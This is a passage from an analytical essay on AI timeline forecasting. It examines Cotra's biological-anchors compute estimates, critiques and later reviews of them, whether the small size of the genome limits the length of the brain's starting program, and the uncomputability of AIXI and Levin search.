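where F is the computation per second of experience, H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, and N is the number of horizons the system must go through. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A program learning to predict the next word finds out almost at once. A program learning to run a company might have to wait a year. In the data Cotra used, N grew somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters, but one horizon per parameter is a fair approximation. For a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds,

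10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP,

which is also her median. The same rule comes within a factor of ten of her medians for the medium horizon (typically 8.8 hours) and the short one (32 seconds).

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten million. Her case for a long horizon is that people learn new skills quickly because evolution selected their ancestors for it, and that selection gave feedback only once a generation. If training has to find a system that is itself a fast learner, each test of a candidate might take months or years of simulated experience. But developers may be able to use a shorter horizon. They can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the final result, and a program can learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned to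 play twenty-minute games well with a horizon of about two minutes.

The **genome anchor** uses the same formula with a much smaller number of parameters, 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution never searched through all possible brains. It searched through genomes, which are far smaller, and developers might do the same. With a horizon of about five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, and one horizon per parameter,

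10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP,

against Cotra's median of 3 × 10³³. In effect this is the price of finding the mind's starting program by trial and error, if the genome argument is right about its length.

Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a system soon, because each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million operations per second of experience, compared with at most about a thousand in an ordinary network running at human speed. The compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues work on this principle, but only for small pictures. She also tested the genome anchor's reasoning, which implied that a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain should be able to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can, after training that cost between $2 million and $3 million. Many laboratories could have paid that in 2020, but nobody had such a network.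 On the neural network reasoning, the same training would cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. She found the genome anchor more believable as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
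| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The weights are judgements, and Cotra said that other people could reasonably choose differently.

### From an amount to a date

To get a date, Cotra also had to forecast how much training compute developers could afford. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of a FLOP to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to reduce the compute required. For the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, she assumed the requirement would halve every three to three and a half years, down to a minimum of a hundredth or a thousandth of the 2020 level.

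A rough calculation shows how these assumptions lead to the middle of the century. Cotra reckoned that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. The middle of her weighted range is near 3 × 10³⁴, nearly a hundred million times as much. Spending, prices and methods together improve by a factor of

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.26 ≈ 2.35

a year, which closes the gap around 2045. The ceiling on spending takes effect a few years before that and pushes the date towards 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the full result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

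*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement, where her estimate still spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, and relatively little on prices, spending and methods. She said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one study, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at an image-recognition score but can't measure their progress towards a system that nobody has built.

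### Kidneys, leaves and algorithms

All the neural network figures depend on an estimate of how far the methods of 2020 fell short of the brain. In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph questioned the basis for that estimate, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports. Cotra had guessed that 2020 methods were about 2.5 orders of magnitude (300 times) less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included the efficiency of dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and a graphics processor compared with the brain in FLOP per watt. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these have nothing to do with learning algorithms and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

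The part of the report that sets out the anchors uses different factors, one order of magnitude for running compute and three for the lifetime anchor, but some of the reasoning is the same. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra cites Paul Christiano's comparison, in which human technologies use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to make.

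This matters because Cotra's forecast counts algorithmic progress from 2020. Someone using the same comparisons with kidneys and leaves in 2000 would have started from about the same requirement and, at one halving every three years, expected it to fall a hundredfold by 2020. Cotra instead started from the full requirement in 2020. The comparisons can't settle which forecast is right, so the requirement could easily be a hundred times too high or too low. The objection is weaker against the amount of training data she assumed, which she based on the neural networks of the time. Alexander found the objection interesting enough to ask his readers whether everyone had missed it.

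### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of biological comparison, which the essay's subtitle calls "the trick that never works". As Alexander's 2022 essay summarises the argument, the computation a process uses depends on its algorithm, and there is no reason to expect AI researchers' algorithms to be anywhere near as efficient as nature's. On this view, laboratory research and the evolution of nematodes are such different ways of designing something that the computation used by one is no guide to the computation needed by the other. Yudkowsky also expected somebody to find a new kind of method before 2050. Forecasters can't represent such a change as a steady percentage improvement, just as nobody could have predicted when people would fly by assuming steady improvement in the materials of 1900.

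Yudkowsky's essay includes an imaginary dialogue in which Open Philanthropy answers that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it, and that the same method applied in earlier years would also have given a date around 2050. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another biological estimate that put human-level AI thirty years away.

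Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out, but defended a more modest use of her method, which was to set limits on the date.

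This is a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor. Evolution produced human intelligence, so its total computation is a plausible ceiling on what engineers would need, even if they work in a completely different way. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against the anchors in the middle of the range, which produce the median. Also, a ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP limits the date only if the forecaster is right about how fast affordable computing grows.

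### What the reviews found

Tom Davidson extended the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He let spending rise faster as AI became more valuable, and let AI systems take over some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. He guessed that full human-level AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as a system that can do a fifth of people's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen year. These changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

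In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with the growth that Epoch AI had since measured. Alexander used this comparison in his review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By Alexander's figures, physical training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold for the two combined, with algorithms improving by only 30 per cent a year, which leaves about 2.8-fold for physical compute. Their estimates were therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 for hardware and 2.3 for algorithms, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Crox's own figures differ somewhat, at about 2.5-fold assumed and 12-fold measured.

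The effect on the dates is large. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grew at a constant rate from there, it would reach each anchor's median in these years.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
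| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates at 3.6-fold growth are earlier than Cotra's because she expected growth to slow down. The dates at 10.7-fold growth are optimistic because companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. Even so, the faster rate brings the whole range, from a child's brain to half a billion years of evolution, within twelve years. Cotra spent most of her effort choosing between anchors, but that choice matters much less when growth is that fast.

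The table also shows how defenders could think that the model was insensitive to algorithmic progress. Anyone who tried values slightly different from Cotra's would have seen little effect. If better methods had halved the requirement every two years instead of about every three, the medium-horizon date would have moved by only a year or two. Even the 16-month halving in the image-recognition study, without Cotra's adjustment, would have brought it forward by only three or four years, to 2037. But the true value was much further from hers, and a threefold gain every year, with no change in her hardware assumptions, brings the date forward by eight years.

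Some critics had questioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that her complicated model depended on an assumption that Moore's Law would continue, but also remarked that her algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also thought she was too confident because she had used single values rather than ranges for the price and algorithmic trends.

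Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get a date of about 2030, but Alexander mentions only one, the use of Epoch AI's growth rates. The growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 only to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and so cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. With both changes, the central forecast was 2028 and the average over several scenarios was about 2030. Crox admitted that the estimate of current automation was hard to ground in evidence. The corrected date therefore depends partly on measured growth and partly on a new guess about the compute requirement, which was already the hardest thing to estimate.

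Alexander makes two other mistakes. He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and his 2022 essay gave 10⁴³, but Cotra's report has 10⁴¹. This doesn't affect the median, because the anchor is at the far end of the range and has a tenth of the weight. He also says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not human-level. But Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback in training, which has no fixed relation to the length of task the finished system can do. Under her short-horizon anchor, success would come at around 10³¹ FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute would have reached between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ by the end of 2026, so nobody has tested that anchor yet. There is stronger evidence against the lifetime anchor, because developers passed its median in about 2025 by the same reckoning, and no system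 yet does the full range of people's intellectual work.

Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about nearly everything except one number, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. He counts the reasoning models of 2024, which do much more computation before they answer, as a kink in the existing trend. This is debatable, because those models gained a lot of ability from computation done while running, which Cotra's formula leaves out, so growth in training compute can't explain all of the recent progress. Yudkowsky has so far done better than Cotra on the date itself. He argued that human-level AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody would find better ones, and Alexander accepts that the first now looks likely.

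A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that perhaps social pressure had largely settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had chosen a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. The commenter then pointed to Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040. It lists about five changes, none of which is simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. Cotra wrote that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking with people "rather than updates from events in the world". Her median could move that far without any new measurement, though this doesn't show bias.

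In the reviews, most of the error was in the software term, which seems to support people who think ideas matter more than hardware. Defenders of the view that computing power buys the software can reply that much algorithmic progress also depends on computing, because developers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this dependence into a model of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length and training compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the model, slower growth in compute leads to slower growth in ability. But the model assumes that software can't keep accelerating without more hardware, and the data can't show whether that is true because both quantities grew steadily throughout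 the period.

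## Whether the genome limits the length of the program

Cotra's genome anchor and the hope that people could write the mind's starting program both depend on the inference that this program must be short because the genome is small. The best-known argument about this inference was between Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers, on blogs in August 2010.

### Myers against Kurzweil

Press reports had quoted Kurzweil as telling a conference that the genome contains the brain's design, so a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers called the premise "utterly false". He argued that DNA holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic that governs how cells use them, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it's the data,"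 he wrote, and the program is the whole process of development. To derive a brain from DNA, one would have to simulate that process, starting with how each protein folds and interacts with thousands of others.

One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would shrink it to about 12 bytes, yet biologists could find out what it does only by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others. The 12-byte figure is wrong because Kurzweil's compression relies on removing repeated stretches of DNA, which doesn't shrink a sequence that occurs only once. Each amino acid is one of 20 kinds, so RHEB takes 184 × log₂ 20 ≈ 800 bits, or 100 bytes. The example also concerns how hard a protein is to understand rather than how long its description is, and even a 100-byte program can take people years to understand.

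Kurzweil replied that he had allowed two decades for the work, not one as reported. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and it was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". So neither man thought anyone could read the brain's design directly from its DNA, but they still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits how complex the design can be.

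In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers argued that the genome does not limit the length of the program. If a process starts with some information and later interactions keep adding more, the initial amount does not limit how much the result contains. He compared Kurzweil's inference to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that little information is needed to make operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word. Even a perfect imitation of the processor would not include the game *Halo: Reach*, because somebody has to buy the code and load it.

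The comparison is sound but incomplete. Programmers wrote the game elsewhere, so the size of the chip alone cannot limit the size of the game. But the chip and everything people load onto it do limit it together. The equivalent limit for a brain would include the genome and everything else that goes into the brain, and Myers did not try to add up those other inputs.

His objection to Kurzweil's dates was stronger. "Why not say 5 years? Why not 50?" he asked, since Kurzweil had given no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn. Even a correct limit on the length of a program would not be enough to set a date.

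### What the bound says

Call a description of a newborn's brain a working design if any brain built to it would behave and learn as a newborn's does. The genome argument then amounts to

K(working design) ≤ |genome| + |egg| + |physics| + |womb| + c.

Here |egg| is the information in the fertilised egg's machinery, |physics| is the length of the laws of physics and chemistry, |womb| is whatever useful information reaches the embryo from outside, and c is the length of a program that puts these together and extracts the design. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) gives much the same limit in words, as the relevant data in the fertilised egg plus whatever flowed in after conception.

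If information means description length, development by a fixed rule adds almost none, contrary to Myers's claim that development keeps adding information. Each state of the embryo can be worked out from the previous state and the rule. The only extra information needed is when to stop, and picking out one step among a billion takes 30 bits. Interactions between cells can therefore produce very intricate tissue without adding to the description length, just as a short program can print any number of digits of pi. Only chance and outside influences can make the description longer.

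A counting argument leads to the same conclusion. If we hold the egg, the physics and the womb fixed, and ignore chance for now, each genome leads to one design. A genome of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so it can select among at most 2ⁿ designs. Ten bits, for example, can select among at most 1,024 designs, however complex the development that follows.

However, counting alone does not show that any of those designs is simple. In *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), the science blogger Dynomight imagines someone who keeps sending a friend the same three one-megabyte pictures of pet rabbits. Once the friend has copies, one or two bits are enough to identify a picture, but only because the friend already has the three megabytes. A genome could work the same way if the egg contained a library of brain designs. The argument therefore depends on how much the other terms add.

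The genome term, at least, is generous, because much of the genome concerns the rest of the body and its size is a poor guide to how much information it has to hold. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, but this doesn't suggest that its brain needs 40 times as much design. Dynomight proposes measuring the shortest DNA that would still produce the same person, and guesses that it would be 75 to 98 per cent shorter. Counting both parents' copies, this leaves 30 to 375 megabytes. The essay's own figures are twice as high because it counts the two bits per base pair twice. The true number is unknown because nobody yet knows what much of the genome does.

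### How much the decoder holds

DNA does nothing without a decoder that matches it. *Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a complete yeast genome placed in a human cell would make no protein, because the human cell's machinery does not recognise the signals that switch yeast genes on. But a decoder that works only with a particular genome is not necessarily complicated, so the example does not show that the decoder is large.

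*A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) accepts that a full count should include the procedure that turns genes into a brain, but assumes that this procedure is much smaller than the description of the untrained brain. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute.

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, describe the decoder in more detail. They compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. After training on pictures of horses, the second half of the network can turn a new list into a picture of a horse that never existed. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing, DNA is the list, and the growing embryo is the half that rebuilds. They prefer this to calling the genome a blueprint, since no stretch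 of DNA corresponds to a part of the body, or a program, since cells do not carry out a list of instructions in order. Instead, thousands of genes jointly constrain what cells tend to do, and the cells organise themselves into a body within those constraints.

At first, the analogy seems to weaken the genome argument. In an artificial picture generator, the decoder is usually far bigger than the code it reads. If a code of 100 numbers feeds a decoder with 10 million connection strengths, nearly everything the system has learned about horses is in the decoder, and we can infer almost nothing about how much that is from the length of the code. If embryos worked like this, the full design could be enormous even if the genome were tiny.

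But Mitchell and Cheney also describe an important difference between the two, which is that an embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows. The egg starts with proteins and with chemical packaging that leaves some stretches of its DNA open and others closed. The previous generation's genome directed the making of both. Since the mother's genome is nearly the same as the child's, the genome term already includes most of the information in the decoder, and adding it separately would count it twice. Mitchell and Cheney allow that it may be better to regard the genome and the egg together as the generative model. This weakens the argument only slightly, unless the egg carries a lot of information that did not come from any genome.

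A crude estimate suggests it does not. Humans have about 20,000 genes. Recording how much of each gene's protein the egg contains, and roughly where, at 10 bits apiece, takes

20,000 × 20 = 400,000 bits,

or 50 kilobytes. Suppose also that every base pair carried its own yes-or-no chemical mark. This would add 3 billion bits, half as much again as the genome. The exact position of every molecule would take vastly more, but molecules in a cell move about constantly, and an embryo that depended on their exact positions would not survive. The estimate leaves out larger structures in the cell, such as membranes, so it is a guide to scale and no more.

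Mitchell and Cheney stress that the genome does not have to specify how proteins fold, how membranes stretch or how tissues stick together, because physics determines these. The underlying laws are short, so they add little to the description length. But a programmer who wanted to use the genome as it stands would have to simulate the chemistry, and description length does not measure how long that simulation would run. A programmer who understood the resulting wiring could write its rules directly and ignore the molecules. A simple wiring rule may take one line of code, however complex the process that produces the wiring in an embryo. Some rules that chemistry implements easily may need long code, but the programmer can also leave out everything in the genome that keeps cells fed and repaired. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the length of the genome is only a rough guide to the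 length of a program people could use.

The environment also supplies information. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes "developmental compression", in which a cue from the environment, or from another process in the embryo, replaces information that the genome would otherwise have to hold. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that mostly sides with Myers, objects that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language.

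This is a good reason not to draw the line sharply at birth, and Kurzweil had written as if a finished brain existed before any interaction. But it does less to weaken the bound on program length. Evolution can rely only on cues that nearly every embryo or infant receives, and an engineer can supply these too, with a camera, a simulated body and recordings of speech. Without them, a program might never develop properly, however good its code. They add more to the data a developer must provide than to the code anyone has to write.

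Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) updates Myers's side of the argument. The human genome contains hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, sometimes from millions of base pairs away. Each may affect several genes. Proteins that activate a gene in one type of cell can suppress it in another. The genome biologist Wendy Bickmore finds it "embarrassing" that her field still does not know where all the enhancers are. AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome are designed to learn the connection between sequence and effect from examples, but Bickmore points out that they lack data on how the body's many cell types change during development.

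All this strengthens the case that nobody will soon work out a brain's design from its DNA. But the enhancers are themselves DNA, so they count toward the same 6 billion bits. If there are a million of them, the genome has at most 6,000 bits for each. The article also cites the biologist Adrian Woolfson, who considers layers of information outside the genome "equally important". Those layers could raise the bound, but the article doesn't estimate how much information its examples, such as diet, gut microbes and culture, supply to a developing brain.

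### Differences between brains

Myers's other objection was that the genome does not specify the differences between neurons. He agreed with Kurzweil that the cortex contains similar elements repeated many times, but wrote that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell there, is "as unique as a snowflake" and that these differences matter.

The genome is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections. *Lost in translation* concludes from this that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from one person to the next.

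For a programmer, this implies almost the opposite of what Myers suggested. Any detail the genome does not determine comes from chance or experience, and no particular set of chance details can be essential, since identical twins have working brains that are wired differently. Myers is probably right that a brain made of identical neurons would not work, but a program can vary them with a random-number generator, as CerebroSim does with its connections.

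Suppose a program uses a random seed to simulate the effects of chance, and a fraction q of seeds produces a working brain. A programmer who tries one seed after another will need about 1/q attempts, and recording the seed that worked takes about log₂(1/q) bits. That is a fraction of a bit if nine in ten seeds work, and 20 bits if only one in a million does. Either way, the seed adds almost nothing to the length of the program, though a million attempts could require a great deal of computation. Copying a particular person's brain would take more information, because the program would have to include the details that chance and experience produced in that person.

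Simulations support the idea that networks can tolerate this kind of randomness. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reviews work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), who used an evolutionary search to set the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another nearby, but left the individual connections to chance. The resulting networks of spiking neurons could do some basic computations and control movement without learning. Mitchell and Cheney go further and regard the noise in development as essential, because it forces evolution to find designs that work despite it.

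### What experience adds

The bound stops applying once a brain starts to learn from the world. For an adult, the corresponding limit is

K(adult mind) ≤ K(newborn's design) + |experience| + c,

plus whatever chance has contributed to that person in particular. The second term can be far larger than the first. *A nonclassical symbolic theory* makes the same division, with megabytes for an untrained brain and terabytes for one with twenty years of training, and recommends looking for the untrained one first.

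Myers's comparison with the processor is right on this point. The genome contains no French vocabulary, no organic chemistry and no map of anyone's home town, so we can't tell from its size how much of this an adult knows. But a child learns these things without anyone writing them into its brain by hand, and a machine could learn them too if engineers had the child's starting program.

Zador gives examples of how innate abilities and learning work together. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the maps depend on the places the rats visit. Monkeys raised without seeing a face still prefer faces when they first see them, but have to learn which face belongs to whom. A starting program may well need many such prepared structures, and they all have to fit within the bound set by the genome.

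### Growing networks from compact rules

Some animals are born with skills as well as the ability to learn. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. The bound implies that compact rules can produce the wiring for such skills, because animals have that wiring and their genomes are small. Experiments can show how easily compact rules do this in artificial networks, and for which tasks.

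The simplest test by Shuvaev and colleagues was their digit-recognising network, which reached 94 per cent accuracy without training after a 322-fold compression. Their method alternates between training the large network briefly on its task and training the small "genomic" network to reproduce the large one's connections. The small network's imperfect copy becomes the starting point for the next round. For the digits, they repeated this 500 times, until the wiring was both good at the task and easy to compress.

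Shuvaev and colleagues also tried video games. In BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, the full network had 3.3 million adjustable numbers. A genomic network with about 10,000 produced a player that performed almost perfectly in its first game, and performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results for Space Invaders were similar. A simulated running cheetah was harder. The researchers highlight a compression of only 4.9-fold, at which the cheetah ran nearly as well on its first attempt as after full training. Performance fell modestly as they compressed further.

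Compression also helped the cheetah. Networks trained from random connections often made it move forward in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, while the compressed networks made it run normally. When the experimenters increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner because the others had to unlearn the odd movements.

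Compressed wiring helped with some new tasks but not others. It had not helped the digit networks to sort clothing, but wiring from a network trained on colour photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, and a version regenerated from 92 times fewer numbers did just as well. When the experimenters passed on only the first layer, which detects simple features, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed layer. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

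These results are encouraging for the genome argument but are not enough to establish it. On the photographs, compression gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster afterward. A mind's starting program is above all good at learning, and Shuvaev and colleagues did not change the learning method. They suggest that future work could compress learning rules along with wiring.

The modest compression ratios are a less serious problem. In this scheme the genomic network does not store a label for each neuron. It only needs enough inputs to read two labels, and the labels grow with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For 10¹¹ neurons, each label takes 37 bits, so a first layer of 30 units would need only

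2 × 37 × 30 = 2,220

connection strengths. A very small set of rules can therefore wire a network of any size. It is much harder to say whether any set that small would produce a useful brain.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested networks on tasks that can be made steadily harder. The networks received a stream of ones and zeros. In the parity task, a network had to determine whether the last n digits added up to an odd or an even number, for every n up to a maximum N. In the matching task, it had to compare the latest digit with earlier ones. Each network began as a single module of 20 to 80 neurons. Whenever its accuracy exceeded 98 per cent, the experimenters added a copy of the module and raised N by one.

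The modules were identical inside, so only the connections between them and the output connections still had to be set. In one version, ordinary training adjusted every connection between modules separately. For modules of 80 neurons and N = 40, this involved 38 links of 6,400 connections each, or about 243,000 numbers. In the other version, a small generator calculated each connection from the positions of its two neurons and the module's number. Based on the dimensions Hamidi and colleagues give, the generator needed only a few thousand numbers, and that total hardly grew as the tasks became harder.

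The compact networks solved the same tasks. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, they also withstood random changes to their connections better than the directly trained networks. Their wiring was far more regular. Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct 90 per cent of the connections across the first 30 modules, while directly trained networks needed more than 20. However, some generators took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

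However, parity is a regular task. A programmer can solve it in a line or two of code by keeping a running total and noting whether it is odd. The same step works for any N, so there was a short solution for a small generator to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence that compact rules can solve harder versions of a task when each version repeats the same operation, but weak evidence about abilities that may consist of many different operations, such as those Minsky had in mind.

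### What is left of the argument

Even with generous allowance for information from outside the genome, the starting program would be far smaller than a full wiring list. If the egg, the womb and all other outside sources contributed nine times as much information as the genome, the total would be 7.5 gigabytes, still about 60,000 times smaller than Zador's list of connections. If Woolfson's "equally important" meant equal in bits, the total would be only twice the genome's. To close the gap, the outside sources would have to supply hundreds of thousands of times as much information as DNA, and do so reliably in every generation. Nothing in Myers's posts or in the newer work on gene regulation suggests a source that large.

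The claim that people could write the program is much weaker. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, 7.5 gigabytes is 300 million lines, ten times the upper limit for the genome alone. Kurzweil's own estimate of a million lines also depends on the decoder adding almost nothing that an engineer would have to write. Mitchell and Cheney give good reasons to think that most of the decoder's information comes from the genome. But in their account, each trait depends on many genes and each gene affects many traits, which makes the genome look less like source code that somebody could translate line by line.

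For forecasting, the bound is most useful as evidence against von Neumann's conjecture that the wiring of the visual brain might be its own simplest description. The conjecture is almost certainly false of the brain a child starts with. Von Neumann's figures imply a wiring diagram of some 6 × 10¹³ bits, but a genome with one ten-thousandth as many bits is enough to grow a brain that can learn to see. Adult vision also uses information learned over years of looking at things, which the genome doesn't limit but which nobody had to write down.

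## Whether a short program is easy to find or cheap to run

The genome argument limits how long the mind's starting program needs to be. Forecasters also need to know how long people will take to find that program and how much computing it will use, and they can't work out either from its length.

Some tiny programs run for a surprisingly long time. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time by following a table of ten entries, which takes fewer than 50 bits to write down. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such machine runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before it stops, and that no other machine of this size runs longer before stopping. The proof required settling whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. The previous result of this kind was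 more than forty years old. No program can calculate the maximum for every size of machine.

A longer program is often faster. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the example of calculating the digits of pi, for which there are short, slow programs and long, fast ones. He also mentions RSA, a common encryption method. "Find the two prime factors of this number and use them to decode the message" is a short instruction, but a program that follows it is extremely slow when the number is large.

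### A definition of intelligence on one line

Hutter wanted to know what would remain of the AI problem if computing were free. A program could then play perfect chess by trying every line of play. It still couldn't drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly what driving well consists of. He proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it on one line:

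aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−|q|).

Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ and rₖ are the observation and reward that follow, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The round brackets after each max and Σ show the values it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, would output its observations and rewards so far, followed by one possible future. Each such program is a theory of the world. A theory of |q| bits has weight 2^(−|q|), so one that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI discards theories that contradict its experience, uses the rest to predict the results of every possible plan, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

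A definition of general intelligence can therefore be very short. But Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because no computer can run it. The last sum includes programs that never finish, and no general method can identify them all. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no program can always find even a nearly optimal action and know that it has done so, although a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on one.

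Hutter also designed a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. It tries every program up to a length l, allows each one t steps per decision, and follows the one with the highest provable expected reward. It does at least as well as any program within those limits whose estimates of its own reward have short enough proofs. Hutter showed that AIXItl's length grows with the logarithms of its limits, so writing l = 200 million into it takes 28 bits. However, its time per decision is proportional to t × 2^l.

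Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find a thousand-line program that implements AI. If running time doesn't matter, AIXItl may well be one, and the shortest program with human-level ability may be far smaller than any estimate based on the genome, but it would be too slow to be useful. The genome argument is more informative than description length alone because a brain runs its program fast enough to catch a ball.

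Researchers have tested cruder approximations to AIXI. One learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the computing needed by brute-force versions would grow very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence.

### Blind search

Suppose that nobody has any idea how a mind works, but anyone can recognise a working program when they see one. In the early 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin found a search method for such problems that is the fastest possible, up to a constant factor. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains it as an extension of running two programs side by side and stopping when either gives a correct answer. Levin's search runs all programs side by side, with a share 2^(−|p|) of the time for each program p, and checks every answer. If the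 program someone wants is p* and takes t* steps, including the check, the search finishes within

2^(|p*| + 1) × t*

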